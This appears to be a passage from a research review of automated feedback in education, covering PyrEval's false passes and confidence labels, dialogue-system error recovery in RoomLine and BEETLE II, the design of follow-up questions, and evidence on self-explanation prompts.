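Dey and colleagues also checked whether pupils learned less after false passes, as the Illinois practice study had found. Pupils who left more of their false passes unrevised did slightly worse on a physics test they had also taken before the unit, but the link was not statistically significant. Only 34 pupils had the necessary data.

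### Did pupils trust the high-confidence feedback more?

A larger study appears to show that the labels guided revision. In *NLP-Enabled Automated Feedback about Science Writing*, Kim, Puntambekar and colleagues analysed essays by 337 pupils. The average score rose from 4.35 ideas out of 6 on the first draft to 5.10 on the revision. Changes in the scores for ideas with high and medium labels significantly predicted this improvement, but changes in the score for the idea with a low label did not. The researchers suggest that the labels may have helped pupils understand the feedback and decide how much to trust it.

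The analysis can't support that explanation, because the outcome is the sum of the same scores used as predictors. If a pupil adds a "High" idea and PyrEval ticks it, the pupil's "High" score and total both rise by one, even if the labels were hidden. The sample checklist had only one "Low" idea and three "High" ones, so the "Low" score could affect the total less.

PyrEval also scored the essays, so the higher scores might reflect more ticks rather than better essays. Human checks on the 60 pupils' essays partly resolve this. PyrEval's count rose from 4.25 ideas to 5.22. Corrected for the mistakes the researchers found, it rose from about 3.5 to about 4.4. PyrEval overstated how many ideas the essays contained, but most of the gain was real. The gain can't be credited to the confidence labels, or even to PyrEval alone, because pupils also had lessons on sample essays and a second chance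 to write.

### Pupils' opinions of the feedback

In a later study, *Factors Influencing Students' Perceptions of Automated Feedback and Their Impact on Revision*, Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues asked 339 pupils whether they agreed with eight statements about PyrEval, such as "The automated feedback was accurate." About 87% were positive overall, although around half said they understood the feedback but didn't know how to use it to revise. None of the statements mentioned the confidence labels.

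These opinions did not predict whether a pupil made substantial revisions, but the odds of doing so fell by 24% with each additional tick. For a pupil with typical opinions, the fitted model gives about an 88% chance of substantial revision after two ticks and 71% after six. Pupils with more ticks may have had less to fix. But PyrEval ticked 45% of the ideas missing from the 60 first drafts checked earlier, so some pupils with full marks probably still had ideas to add.

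Pupils with more ticks also rated the feedback more highly, so a system that gives more false passes could get better ratings while giving pupils less reason to revise. Pupils who liked the feedback more did improve more, but only by a quarter of an idea for a ten-point difference on the opinion scale, which has a 24-point range. This is again by PyrEval's count.

### Testing the column properly

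The PyrEval studies give good evidence that pupils leave most false passes alone, even when they have been taught about the software's mistakes and can see a confidence label. The studies give almost no evidence about whether an accurate label would help, because the labels were inaccurate and every pupil had them.

A controlled trial would give all pupils the same lessons and checklist but choose at random who sees the confidence column. The labels would have to come from recent essays, and ideally a third group would see confidence based on their own sentences. The people marking the two drafts should not see PyrEval's ticks.

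Such a trial could be fairly small because PyrEval makes many false passes, averaging more than one per pupil in the 60 first drafts. To detect a rise from 22% to 40% in the share of false passes that pupils revise, each group would need roughly 100 false passes, or about 90 pupils. It would also need some extra pupils because one pupil's revisions tend to be alike. The 238 pupils from whom Dey and colleagues drew their sample would have been about enough for two groups.

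The trial could also test the warning the teacher gave in the recorded lessons. The teacher said that a green tick "does not guarantee that it is correct", explained that false passes were more common than false fails, and told pupils to check the ticked ideas after dealing with the question marks. One pupil then joked to a classmate that all their ticks might really be question marks. Kim, Ha and colleagues studied what was said and did not count revisions, so it is unknown whether the warning led anyone to fix a false pass. A spoken warning reaches the whole room, so researchers would have to assign it to whole classes, which would require many more pupils.

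## Asking the learner to explain

A hedge such as PyrEval's question mark leaves learners to work out whether anything is wrong, while a follow-up question draws out more of their reasoning. Designers of conversational software had to decide what to ask long before language models, because their systems often failed to understand what people said or typed.

### Recovering from not understanding

A detailed comparison comes from outside education. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, studied RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms at a university. It had ten ways to respond when it could get no meaning from what a caller had said. For one group of callers it chose among them at random, and the researchers counted how often it understood the next reply correctly. Seven of the ten are shown here:

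| Response | Next reply understood |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Explain the situation and give sample replies | 58.5% |
| Repeat the question | 49.2% |
| Ask the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Only report that there was a problem | 35.7% |
| Ask the caller to repeat the reply | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | 31.2% |

Moving on probably worked well because one failure makes another more likely, and a new question interrupts the run of failures. A booking system can often reach the same goal in another way. A tutor can also move on, but the new question has to test the same idea to show whether the pupil understood it.

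For a second group, a human operator listened to the caller and chose the response. The success rate of "please repeat" rose from 33.7% to 53.0%, presumably because the operator used it when repetition could help, such as after a burst of noise. Non-native English speakers gained most, completing 57.4% of their bookings compared with 31.6% in the first group. Native speakers completed 85.2% in both groups. Matching the response to the cause of the failure may therefore help most with speakers whose speech the system often gets wrong.

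RoomLine also made the opposite mistake of acting on a wrong interpretation. In Bohus and Rudnicky's model, each such misunderstanding hurt the chance of a successful booking a little over twice as much as each failure to understand. To avoid misunderstandings, the system rejected low-confidence interpretations, but about 40% of those it rejected were correct. A tutor with a strict threshold will also ask many learners to explain answers it read correctly.

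### BEETLE II, an electricity tutor

Most of RoomLine's failures came from speech recognition, so BEETLE II, which taught basic electricity through typed conversation, is a closer comparison. Students predicted what a circuit would do, built it in a simulator and explained the result. The program used hand-written language rules to compare each explanation with the expected one and list the parts that were present, missing or contradicted.

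In early trials, the program only told students that it had not understood. *Dealing with Interpretation Errors in Tutorial Dialogue* (Dzikovska, Callaway and colleagues, 2009) reports that some students then resubmitted almost the same sentence, while others rephrased it in increasingly complicated ways, which caused further failures. Even after an hour, students had no accurate idea of which wordings the program could handle.

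The team therefore wrote recovery messages with an apology, a description of the problem and a next step. The next step was first a request to rephrase, then a vague hint, then a more specific one, and finally the full answer. The team decided against sample replies like RoomLine's because a sample would often have been the answer. They also avoided choices such as "connected or not connected", which would have let students recognise the answer instead of recalling it.

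In one conversation from the trials, the program asked a student what makes a bulb light up. The student wrote that the bulb has to be in a closed circuit with a battery, which was nearly right, but the lesson's term was "closed path". The program replied that there was a problem with the idea of a closed circuit, without mentioning that it would accept "closed path". The student then wrote that the bulb has to be connected to a battery, which was worse because a connection alone isn't enough. After two longer attempts also failed, the program gave the answer.

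*BEETLE II* (Dzikovska, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2014) later sorted the failures in 35 students' sessions into four types. The last two columns show how each type's frequency correlated with students' learning and with their satisfaction with the tutor. A negative number means that students who had that type of failure more often learned less or were less satisfied.

| Problem | What the message contained | Cases | Learning | Satisfaction |
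|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable interpretation | A request to rephrase, with no reason | 328 | −0.29 | −0.48 |
| One word, phrase or pronoun not understood | The word or phrase | 572 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Wrong kind of answer | The kind expected, such as the name of an object | 100 | −0.38 | −0.30 |
| Terms combined in a way the program's model of circuits ruled out | The rule, such as "Bulbs can be lit, but not circuits" | 325 | −0.39 or −0.48 | −0.23 |

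The paper gives both figures for learning in the last row. Students seemed to dislike the failures that came with no explanation, but only the last two types had a statistically significant link with learning. In those two types, the program told students what it expected, but students who kept running into the problem still learned less.

*The impact of interpretation problems on tutorial dialogue* (Dzikovska, Moore and colleagues, 2010), an earlier analysis apparently of the same experiment, also found that unusual terminology was associated with less learning. It distinguished nine types of failure. Combining terms in a way the program ruled out, as in "the path is damaged", had a correlation of −0.55 with learning. Using none of the lesson's terms, as in "voltage is electricity", had correlations of −0.42 with learning and −0.57 with satisfaction. Only one kind of message made the problem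 it addressed significantly rarer. When an answer missed the point of the question, this message named the kind of thing expected, such as a component.

The experiment also had a version of BEETLE II that sent no recovery messages and gave the correct answer after every reply. In that version, students who combined terms wrongly did not learn less (the correlation was 0.26, not significant). If students misused terms only because they were weaker, those who did so should have learned less in both versions. The recovery messages may therefore have done some harm, or the full answer may have repaired the confusion. With about 38 students in each group and dozens of correlations, some of this could be chance.

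The version that gave the answer did at least as well overall. In the 2014 analysis, its students achieved 65% of their possible improvement on a test, compared with 61% for those who got questions and hints, but the difference was not significant. They also rated the tutor higher (3.33 out of 5, compared with 2.57). Both groups had first answered the same explanation questions, so the comparison tested what to do after an explanation. When a system often fails to understand learners, further questions may be no better than a model answer.

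A current language model would have no trouble with "closed circuit". But it will also interpret almost any sentence, including many replies that BEETLE II would have rejected, and its interpretation may be wrong. The learner may not notice the error. Students' satisfaction with BEETLE II was significantly linked to how often it reported that it had not understood them, but not to how often it misinterpreted their answers.

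Dzikovska and colleagues reported in 2010 that the apologies also led students to believe that their answers might be correct and that the program merely couldn't understand them. Only 25% of the answers it couldn't interpret were correct, compared with 67% of the others. A message can still fairly attribute doubt to the system, but if the lesson is meant to teach a term, the message should ask for it. One of the project's human tutors praised a student's own wording and then asked, "could you also use the term closed path?"

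### Four kinds of question

A pupil works out that (−8) − (−5) is −3 and explains, "8 minus 5 is 3, and it's negative." This explanation could come from a pupil who understands that taking away −5 moves the total up from −8 to −3, or from one who is using the faulty rule from Imran and Bulathwela's study and adding a minus sign just because the question contains negatives.

| Question | Example |
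|---|---|
| Variant problem | "What is (−5) − (−8)?" |
| Missing step | "You took 5 from 8 and got 3. How did you choose the sign?" |
| Open question | "How did you get this?" |
| Checklist | "Make sure your explanation covers what you did with the minus signs and how you chose the sign of the answer." |

The variant problem exposes the faulty rule because the rule gives −3 again, when the correct answer is 3. An answer key can mark the reply, so the system doesn't have to classify a second explanation after an uncertain result on the first. But the designer needs to know which faulty rule to test for. A pupil who has memorised a different one, "negative if the bigger number comes first", gets both problems right but would answer −3 instead of −13 to (−8) − 5.

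Variants also work for ideas that aren't numerical. The pupil who explained why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one could be asked which spoon would feel hotter after an hour in a car at 50°C. Someone who thinks metal is naturally cold will probably choose the wooden one. Someone who has touched a hot seat-belt buckle may choose the metal one from experience, so this variant needs a follow-up "why?"

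The system can ask the pupil to explain a missing step, but it has to know which step is missing. "Because they're both negative" suggests the faulty rule, while "I started at −8 and went up 5" suggests a sound method. The teacher learns more from either reply than from 3 or −3 alone, but the classifier has to interpret it.

An open question is useful when the system can't identify which part of an answer it is unsure about, or when the pupil may have used a valid but unanticipated method. However, replies to open questions are also the hardest to judge. BEETLE II could not interpret 29% of answers to questions that asked for an explanation or definition, compared with 7% of answers that only had to identify objects or their properties. A pupil who thinks their first explanation was complete may also just repeat it.

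A checklist can be the same for every pupil, so it doesn't single out anyone's answer. But it reveals what a full explanation contains. If pupils only have to tick boxes, most will probably tick them all, so the system should ask for a sentence on each point.

When a known mistake could have produced the right answer, it is usually best to start with the variant because it is quick to answer and easy to mark. A question about the missing step can follow if the teacher needs to know why the pupil went wrong.

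### Asking without revealing a verdict

A question can give away what the system suspects.

- Weaker: "Are you sure it's negative?"
- Better: "How did you choose the sign?"

The weaker version invites the pupil to change −3 to 3. Quoting the suspicious part of an explanation has a similar effect, so it is safer to quote a step that is correct under either reading, such as taking 5 from 8. The opening words can also suggest that an answer is wrong. BEETLE II began many of its hints with "Hmmmm...", but only for answers it had found fault with, so students could easily have learned to read that as "wrong".

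The program handled predictions better. It responded to both right and wrong predictions with "OK, we'll check your prediction in a moment." In some exercises it then asked students to explain their reasoning. The program didn't have to judge the prediction when it asked, because the simulator later showed who was right.

Neutral wording won't be enough if the system questions only doubtful answers. Suppose it receives 100 answers that look right. It gives 80 of them a 0.95 chance of being right and the other 20 a 0.6 chance. If it questions only those 20, then 8 of the answers it questions (40%) are wrong, compared with 5% of the answers it doesn't question. Pupils who notice this pattern will reasonably take a question to mean "wrong".

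If the system also questions 20 of the confident cases, chosen at random, about 9 of its 40 questions (23%) follow a wrong answer. A question still slightly suggests that the answer was wrong, but most pupils who get one are right. With the illustrative losses used earlier (3 for a false pass and 0.3 for a question), the extra questions add a loss of 6 and prevent a loss of 3 by catching one false pass. The net loss of 3 equals that of one false pass, so the designer should keep the extra questions short.

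The extra questions also help check the system, because the replies show how often it was mistaken when it confidently passed an answer. Another solution is to question every learner on a few chosen exercises, as Khan Academy's conversations do, so that learners can't infer anything about their answer from being questioned. No published study seems to have measured how quickly learners start to treat a question as a judgment on their answer, or how many extra questions it takes to prevent this.

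### Updating on the reply

The reply should change the system's estimate by an amount that depends on how well it separates learners who understand from those who don't. Suppose the pupil with the answer −3 has a 0.6 chance of understanding the method. The odds are then 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The pupil answers the variant correctly with 3. On earlier marked work, 80% of pupils who understood gave that reply and 20% of the others did, so it is four times as likely from a pupil who understands:

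$$\text{new odds} = \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 6, \qquad p = \frac{6}{6+1} \approx 0.86$$

This is still below 0.9, the level at which the earlier rule let the system confirm an answer. For a single reply to raise the probability to 0.9, a pupil who understands would have to be six times as likely to give it as one who doesn't.

If the pupil had answered −3, the same calculation would give odds of 0.375, or a chance of about 0.27. That is below 0.3, the level at which the system may treat the reasoning as faulty. The system can mark −3 wrong on the new problem and start teaching from there, without accusing the pupil of anything.

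When the estimated chance that the pupil understands is 0.86, the system can ask another question or show a hedged pass, such as "Probably correct", with the point to check. A second question is useful only if it tests something new. If it is as informative as the first and independent of it, another good reply raises the estimate to 0.96. If it is nearly the same question, a good reply may be only 1.2 times as likely from a pupil who understands as from one who doesn't, which raises the estimate only to 0.88. After (−5) − (−8), a good second question would be (−8) − 5 or a request to explain the sign.

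The same figures show when more questions stop being worthwhile. The table uses losses of 3 for a false pass and 1 for a false fail, and assumes every question separates pupils as well as the first does. The expected losses don't include the time each question takes.

| Stage | Chance of understanding | Expected loss with a verdict now | Expected loss after one more question | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
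| Before any question | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| After one good reply | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| After two good replies | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |

If each question places a burden of 0.1 on the pupil in time and effort, the system should ask a second one. If the pupil is getting tired of questions and the burden of the next would be 0.2, it should stop after the first. A third question has no value, however small the burden, because even a bad reply would only bring the estimate back to 0.86, and passing the answer would still be better than failing it.

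### When a fluent reply misleads

The 80% and 20% depend on how the classifier reads replies, so a designer has to measure them on real replies. A variant question marked against an answer key is fairly safe. A written explanation is riskier, because a pupil with a misconception can write a confident paragraph with all the right terms. If the classifier accepts replies from 80% of pupils who understand and 50% of those who don't, an accepted reply raises the estimate from 0.6 to only 0.71. A system that still assumed 20% for the second group would put it at 0.86.

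The classifier may also repeat its first mistake. Imran and Bulathwela found that BERT, the smallest model they tested, relied mainly on the pupil's answer in the cases it got wrong and on the explanation in those it got right. If the classifier receives the correct answer −3 alongside a new explanation, that answer could mislead it again. Leaving the first answer out when classifying the reply removes that influence, and a different model could provide a further check.

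Hints also weaken the evidence. In one BEETLE II conversation, the program asked how a damaged bulb compares to an open switch. A student replied that neither allows a closed path, which human markers considered partly correct. The program classified this reply as irrelevant and hinted that the answer should mention a gap. The student wrote, "both create a gap", and the program responded, "Very good." Almost anyone could have put "gap" into a sentence after that hint, so the second reply gave hardly any evidence of understanding, and less than the first reply had.

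BEETLE II kept a running record of the parts of an answer that a student had given over several replies. This is sensible, since a student who writes "the bulb" and later "the battery" shouldn't have to start again. But the record also included content from the program's own hints. One student mentioned a bulb, a battery and a closed path in separate replies but never stated that the bulb and battery must be in the same closed path. The program detected that the statement was still incomplete and supplied the full version. A system that credits understanding should keep the student's contributions separate from its hints and ask the student for one complete statement at the end.

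### When to stop

BEETLE II gave the answer after three or four failed attempts, a limit based on human tutoring. Before building the program, the team had three experienced tutors teach the same material to 30 students by typed chat. If a conversation about a question had not succeeded after three of the tutor's turns, it rarely succeeded later.

A more recent tutor questioned learners for longer before giving the answer. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) had a language model question 99 adults whenever they wrote a wrong equation for a word problem about fencing. The model gave the answer if they still hadn't written a correct equation after six of its messages. It led people to the right equation after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). Practice took an average of 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 minutes for people who only read explanations, but the people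 it questioned reported less frustration.

These participants were paid, and all had given answers already known from an answer key to be wrong. A pupil who is probably right has less to gain from six questions. When the system is unsure about an answer, one or two questions will usually be enough. It should stop sooner if no reply could change the verdict, if the pupil repeats an earlier reply, or if the classifier's confidence has not increased.

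In practice work, the system can then show a model answer without marking the learner's answer right or wrong, and return to the idea later with a new problem. If the answer counts towards a grade, a person should read the whole exchange. The system shouldn't fail an answer only because the learner stopped replying.

### Signs that the questions are failing

Some failures are easy to find in the system's records. If the system asks about the same point twice in a row, it has probably failed to use the first reply. A designer can count these repeats and read a sample to see whether the pupil had already answered. Replies that get longer and more tangled are another warning sign, since BEETLE II's early users rewrote their answers this way when they couldn't tell what was wrong.

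One-word replies suggest that learners are trying to get past the questions. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in which students' messages were mostly bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. According to Asher and colleagues, only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Students chose when to use Khanmigo, so they might write more if an exercise required a reply, but a requirement could equally produce more one-word answers. A short reply is sometimes enough. The system needs only "3" as a reply to (−5) − (−8), but "yes" is almost useless as a reply to "Did you think about the sign?" If replies get shorter during a session, the designer should switch to variants or ask fewer questions.

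Learners who change right answers are harder to detect, because the system may record the change as a success. *An Educator-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent for Scaffolded Feedback in Conceptual Database Design* (2026) describes students who revised their diagrams to fit an inaccurate diagnosis. The classifier that checked the revisions counted these students as having fully taken up the feedback, because their new diagrams met its criteria. Only a person who compares the work from before and after the feedback can find such cases reliably.

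The randomly chosen questions about answers the system is confident in offer an easier way to tell whether pupils take a question to mean they are wrong. Nearly all of those answers are right, so if pupils change many of them after a neutral question, they are reading it that way.

Finally, the system may be unable to judge the reply either. In that case, its confidence stays near 0.6 after the reply, or two replies point in opposite directions. With the figures above, a good reply followed by a bad one returns the estimate to exactly 0.6. If these failures occur mostly with one exercise, the question or the marking guide probably needs rewriting. If they occur mostly with certain pupils, such as those writing in a second language, the classifier may be having trouble with their wording. Those pupils need a person to read their answers, or a version of the exercise that they can answer with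 a number or a drawing.

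## What being asked to explain does for the learner

Asking a follow-up question gives the system more evidence about an answer it was unsure of. Putting the reasoning into words, which psychologists call self-explanation, may also teach the learner something, even if the system misreads the reply.

The more learners gain from explaining, the more often a system should ask them to do it. The cost rule gave each question an illustrative loss of 0.3 for the learner's time and effort. If learners gained 0.2 from explaining, the net loss would be 0.1, and the system should ask whenever the chance that an answer is right is between 0.10 and 0.97. If they gained more than 0.3, it should ask about every answer. Imran and Bulathwela made a similar assumption when they called unnecessary questions benign.

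### Experiments on self-explanation

In a typical experiment, Lin and Atkinson had college students study pictures and animations of the cardiovascular system. Some students then had to answer questions such as "Could you explain how the blood vessels work?", while others had an empty box for notes. The students who explained did better on a multiple-choice test. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) describes this experiment and reports a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of 69 comparisons involving 5,917 learners. Bisra first published the meta-analysis in 2018 with four co-authors.

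Learners who had to explain scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.65. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner who explained did better than about 71% of those who didn't. The size of the benefit depended on what the other learners did:

| What the comparison group got | Comparisons | Advantage of explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Only the material itself | 41 | 0.67 |
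| A ready-made explanation | 6 | 0.35 |
| Another study technique | 7 | 0.30 |
| A mixture of these | 15 | 0.46 |

The second row is the best guide for automated feedback, because feedback that doesn't ask a question usually gives a model answer instead. Learners who produced their own explanations did better than those who were given one. If explaining helped only by adding information missing from the material, both groups should have done equally well. The effort of producing an explanation therefore seems to matter, although the evidence comes from only six comparisons.

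A system can ask learners for an explanation and also give them one. Bisra cites an experiment by Cho and Jonassen in which ready-made explanations worked as well as learners' own, but comparing the two worked better than either. This suits a system that can't judge an answer, because it can ask for an explanation, show a model answer and ask the learner to compare them without giving a verdict.

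The type of request may matter too. Asking learners to define or elaborate a concept had an effect of 0.87, compared with 0.42 for asking them to justify a choice. Asking them to explain their own planning or performance had an effect of only 0.19, which was not statistically significant. A question such as "How did you choose the sign?" is closest to a request for justification, so a system may learn most about a pupil's method from questions that are not the most helpful for the pupil's learning.

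Bisra's own online experiment points to a similar conflict. Its 126 participants received general prompts to explain a text, prompts about specific content, or no prompts. The group with general prompts did best on short-answer questions, although the groups did not differ in how much of the text they could recall. But to find out what a pupil meant by "lets the heat out", a system needs to ask a specific question. However, neither kind of prompt is clearly better for learning. In an experiment by Berthold and colleagues that Bisra also describes, learners gained more conceptual knowledge from completing partly written explanations than from general prompts alone.

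All these figures come from conditions unlike automated feedback. The meta-analysis excluded experiments that combined explaining with feedback and experiments in which learners explained something to another person. A pupil who replies to an automated check explains their own answer to the software and then usually gets a verdict. That verdict might add to the benefit of explaining, or a wrong one might undo it.

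### When explaining wastes time or does harm

Explaining takes time that learners could spend on something else. In a 1994 experiment by Chi and colleagues, eighth-graders who explained each line of a text about blood circulation learned more than those who read each line twice. The students who explained also took almost twice as long, about an hour more.

Few experiments account for the extra time that explaining takes. In Bisra's data, explaining had an effect size of 0.72 in the 16 comparisons where it took longer and 0.41 in the five where both groups took about the same time. That difference could be due to chance, and most of the other studies did not report separate times. McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson gave some primary school children extra maths problems to fill the time that others spent explaining, and the two groups did about equally well.

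The benefit may also fade. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate gains on mathematics tests taken straight after the lesson, but much less evidence of reliable gains in classrooms or after a delay. The immediate gains were larger when learners had help in producing good explanations, help that an empty text box doesn't offer.

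A more awkward problem is that an unsure system may ask learners to explain a mistake. Learning and the Brain's *The Hidden Tradeoffs of Self-Explanation*, a blog post for teachers about a research review, notes that students benefit most from explaining correct information and advises teachers to correct misconceptions before asking for explanations. A system can't follow that advice if it can't determine whether the answer is wrong. If a pupil believes that the metal spoon is colder than the wooden one, asking why may only give the pupil practice in defending the belief.

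One way round this is to have the pupil explain something that is certainly true:

- Riskier: "Explain why your answer is right."
- Safer: "A thermometer shows that both spoons are at 20°C. Why does the metal one still feel colder?"

The safer question gives away part of the answer, which is often a fair price in practice work but not in a test.

### Two courses in which everyone explained

*How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (Ahmad, Karger and Ravi, 2025) describes how a biology course with 1,002 students at the University of California, Davis, tried out required explanations. Students took online practice exams of 25 multiple-choice questions before their three midterms. For every question, they had to rate their confidence and write an explanation before they could go on.

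Students saw feedback after finishing all 25 questions. The software assigned one of four kinds to each question, so that every student got all four: a plain right or wrong, right or wrong with textbook links, GPT-4o comments based on the student's explanation and confidence, or those comments with textbook links. Average scores on the matching midterm questions ranged from 72.6% to 74.5%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

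Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the required explanations and confidence ratings had more impact than the feedback. The trial can't test this, because every student had to explain every answer. The evidence comes from 279 student survey responses and 23 interviews. In the survey, 82.1% said they felt more confident on midterm topics they had practised, but that confidence could come from the practice, the feedback or the explaining.

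In the interviews, one student described feeling fairly sure of an answer and then realising, "I don't actually have a reason to think that." Another was stressed by having to explain and began writing about what was confusing, which sometimes revealed that they knew more than they had thought. A third learned from the AI's comments on their explanation that they had chosen a right answer for a bad reason. In that case, the explanation was useful mainly because it showed the system the student's reasoning.

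Other students admitted writing filler, especially when they had no idea what the answer was. A student with ADHD found it exhausting to explain every answer, and another student saw no point in explaining answers they were completely certain of. Another worried that defending a wrong answer during practice could lead them to repeat it in the exam, a risk that Learning and the Brain also warns teachers about.

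Students also said they often skimmed or ignored the feedback when they had been highly confident and the system marked them right. Having to explain did not stop this. A student who confidently gives a wrong answer that the system marks right may therefore miss the mistake, even after writing out the faulty reasoning.

A smaller study, *Student Experiences with Static versus Adaptive AI Feedback on Self-Explanations* (Ozogul, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), compared two kinds of feedback on students' explanations in a computer science course. In one semester, 36 students compared their explanations with the instructor's sample answers. In another, 50 students got a mark and individual comments from GPT-4o mini.

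Students' confidence in their abilities did not change significantly in either semester, though only 16 and 13 students completed both surveys. Engagement averaged 3.48 out of 5 with sample answers and 3.25 with AI comments. Ozogul and colleagues suggest that comparing answers may have made students think harder, which would fit Cho and Jonassen's result. But the second class also had twice as many questions, on different topics, so the feedback may not be the reason for the difference. Both classes had to explain, so the study also can't measure the effect of explaining.

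The AI's marks are a reason for caution about relying on a system to judge explanations. It marked only 3 of 1,322 explanations incorrect, whereas 18 of 314 received that mark in the first semester. The questions differed, but such a low number suggests that some wrong explanations passed. One of the three incorrect marks also looks like a mistake. The student had written that hierarchical clustering, a way of sorting data into groups, allows groups within groups. The AI marked this incorrect, but its comment included the same fact in the right answer.

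### Required and optional prompts

If explaining helps some learners and annoys others, it could be made optional, but then hardly anyone might choose to do it. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive groups of university students, 13,037 in all, who wrote practice questions and other study material for their classmates.

The first group could request AI comments on a draft. The second got no comments but could open a chat with an AI assistant at any time. The third got comments and was then invited to choose the suggestions worth acting on and discuss them with the assistant.

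In the second group, students opened the chat for only 1.0% of drafts, and they edited only 32 of 15,548 drafts after using it. In the third, students selected suggestions for 63.0% of drafts. They went on to edit 28.9% of drafts, compared with 18.8% in the first group. The real difference is probably smaller, because the 28.9% counts any later edit, while the 18.8% counts only edits made immediately after reading the comments.

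The effect on the quality of the work is uncertain. Classmates' ratings, adjusted for repeated work by the same students, averaged 4.19 out of 5 in the first group, 4.24 in the second and 4.33 in the third. The second group scored higher than the first although it hardly used the AI, so differences between the groups of students can evidently produce small gaps. The third group also had a newer AI model, which may have contributed to its higher ratings.

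This evidence about explaining is indirect, because the optional activity was a chat and students could also skip the invitation. Still, it shows that students may make little use of help they have to seek out. Learners with a false pass are also among the least likely to volunteer an explanation.

Requiring an explanation reaches those learners, and if everyone has to give one, the request isn't a hint that a particular answer is wrong. The requirement also needn't drive students away. Before the second midterm, when the Davis practice exam was optional, 760 students still used it, compared with 836 and 877 when it counted for credit. But students can meet the requirement without thinking, and one who types "I just know it" has spent time without learning anything or giving the system any information.

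For practice work, a sensible compromise is to show the question by default, with a visible way to skip it. Learners who have no idea should be able to say so and go straight to teaching. Ahmad and colleagues similarly suggest letting students with very little confidence skip the explanation. Excusing everyone who feels certain is riskier, because some will be wrong. If a grade depends on the explanation, the question has to be compulsory, since skipping it would give a student an advantage or a disadvantage.

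### Questions can make people check less

Answering a question may also change how people treat the system's next message. The most direct evidence comes from outside education. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 adults used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement the person had been given.

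| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who answered questions were happier and spent less time checking. They accepted more recommendations, both correct and faulty, but were no better at telling the two apart. The gap between the acceptance rates hardly changed, from 22 percentage points to 24. Their trust in the assistant did not change significantly, so surveying trust alone would not have revealed the effect. Most did not find the questions a burden.

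People most often overlooked mistakes on topics they had just discussed. In one scenario, the assistant asked whether the person wanted to install a smart lock themselves. It could then recommend a lock that suited that preference but would arrive after the deadline. People accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere.

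Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that a topic is settled once they have discussed it, or they may look less closely at a recommendation that fits their wishes. The experiment can't separate these, because the recommendations always reflected the answers people had given.

The result applies only partly to learners, because these questions asked what people wanted, not how they had reasoned, and nobody had to learn anything. Questions that make people reason may have the opposite effect. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which such questions made people better at spotting flawed claims. In the Illinois practice study, having to explain may also have kept interviewees from abandoning right answers that the grader had marked wrong.

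Even so, a pupil who answers a question about where the heat comes from and then reads "Correct" could easily conclude that the system has now understood the answer. If the system misread the reply, having asked the question may make the false pass more convincing. The final message should therefore show what the system gave credit for, as the Illinois researchers suggested for any pass.

### Asking only when the system is unsure

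None of these studies tested a system that asks for an explanation only when its confidence is low. The self-explanation experiments prompted everyone in a group, the Davis exam required an explanation for every answer, and Zheng and colleagues' assistant asked its questions whether or not its recommendation would be right. It is therefore unknown how much learners gain from explaining only the answers the system is unsure about.

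Learners who are asked to explain only when the system is unsure would probably gain less than the meta-analysis suggests, because they would explain less. If the system asks about one answer in five and the advantage over a ready-made explanation shrinks in proportion, the effect size would fall from 0.35 to 0.07. A trial with two groups would need about 130 learners per group to detect the larger effect reliably, but more than 3,000 per group to detect the smaller one. One in five is only a guess, and doubtful answers might be the most useful ones to explain. But a single class would be too small to settle the question by comparing end-of-term scores.

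A more practical trial would assign the prompts answer by answer, as the Davis software did with its feedback. Whenever its confidence was low, the software would randomly choose one of three responses. It could show a model answer immediately, ask for an explanation and then show the same model answer, or ask for an explanation and use the reply to decide on a verdict. Learners would later answer a changed version of each question without help. If they did better after the second response than after the first, the benefit would come from explaining. Comparing the second and third would show whether getting a verdict based on their reply helps learners.
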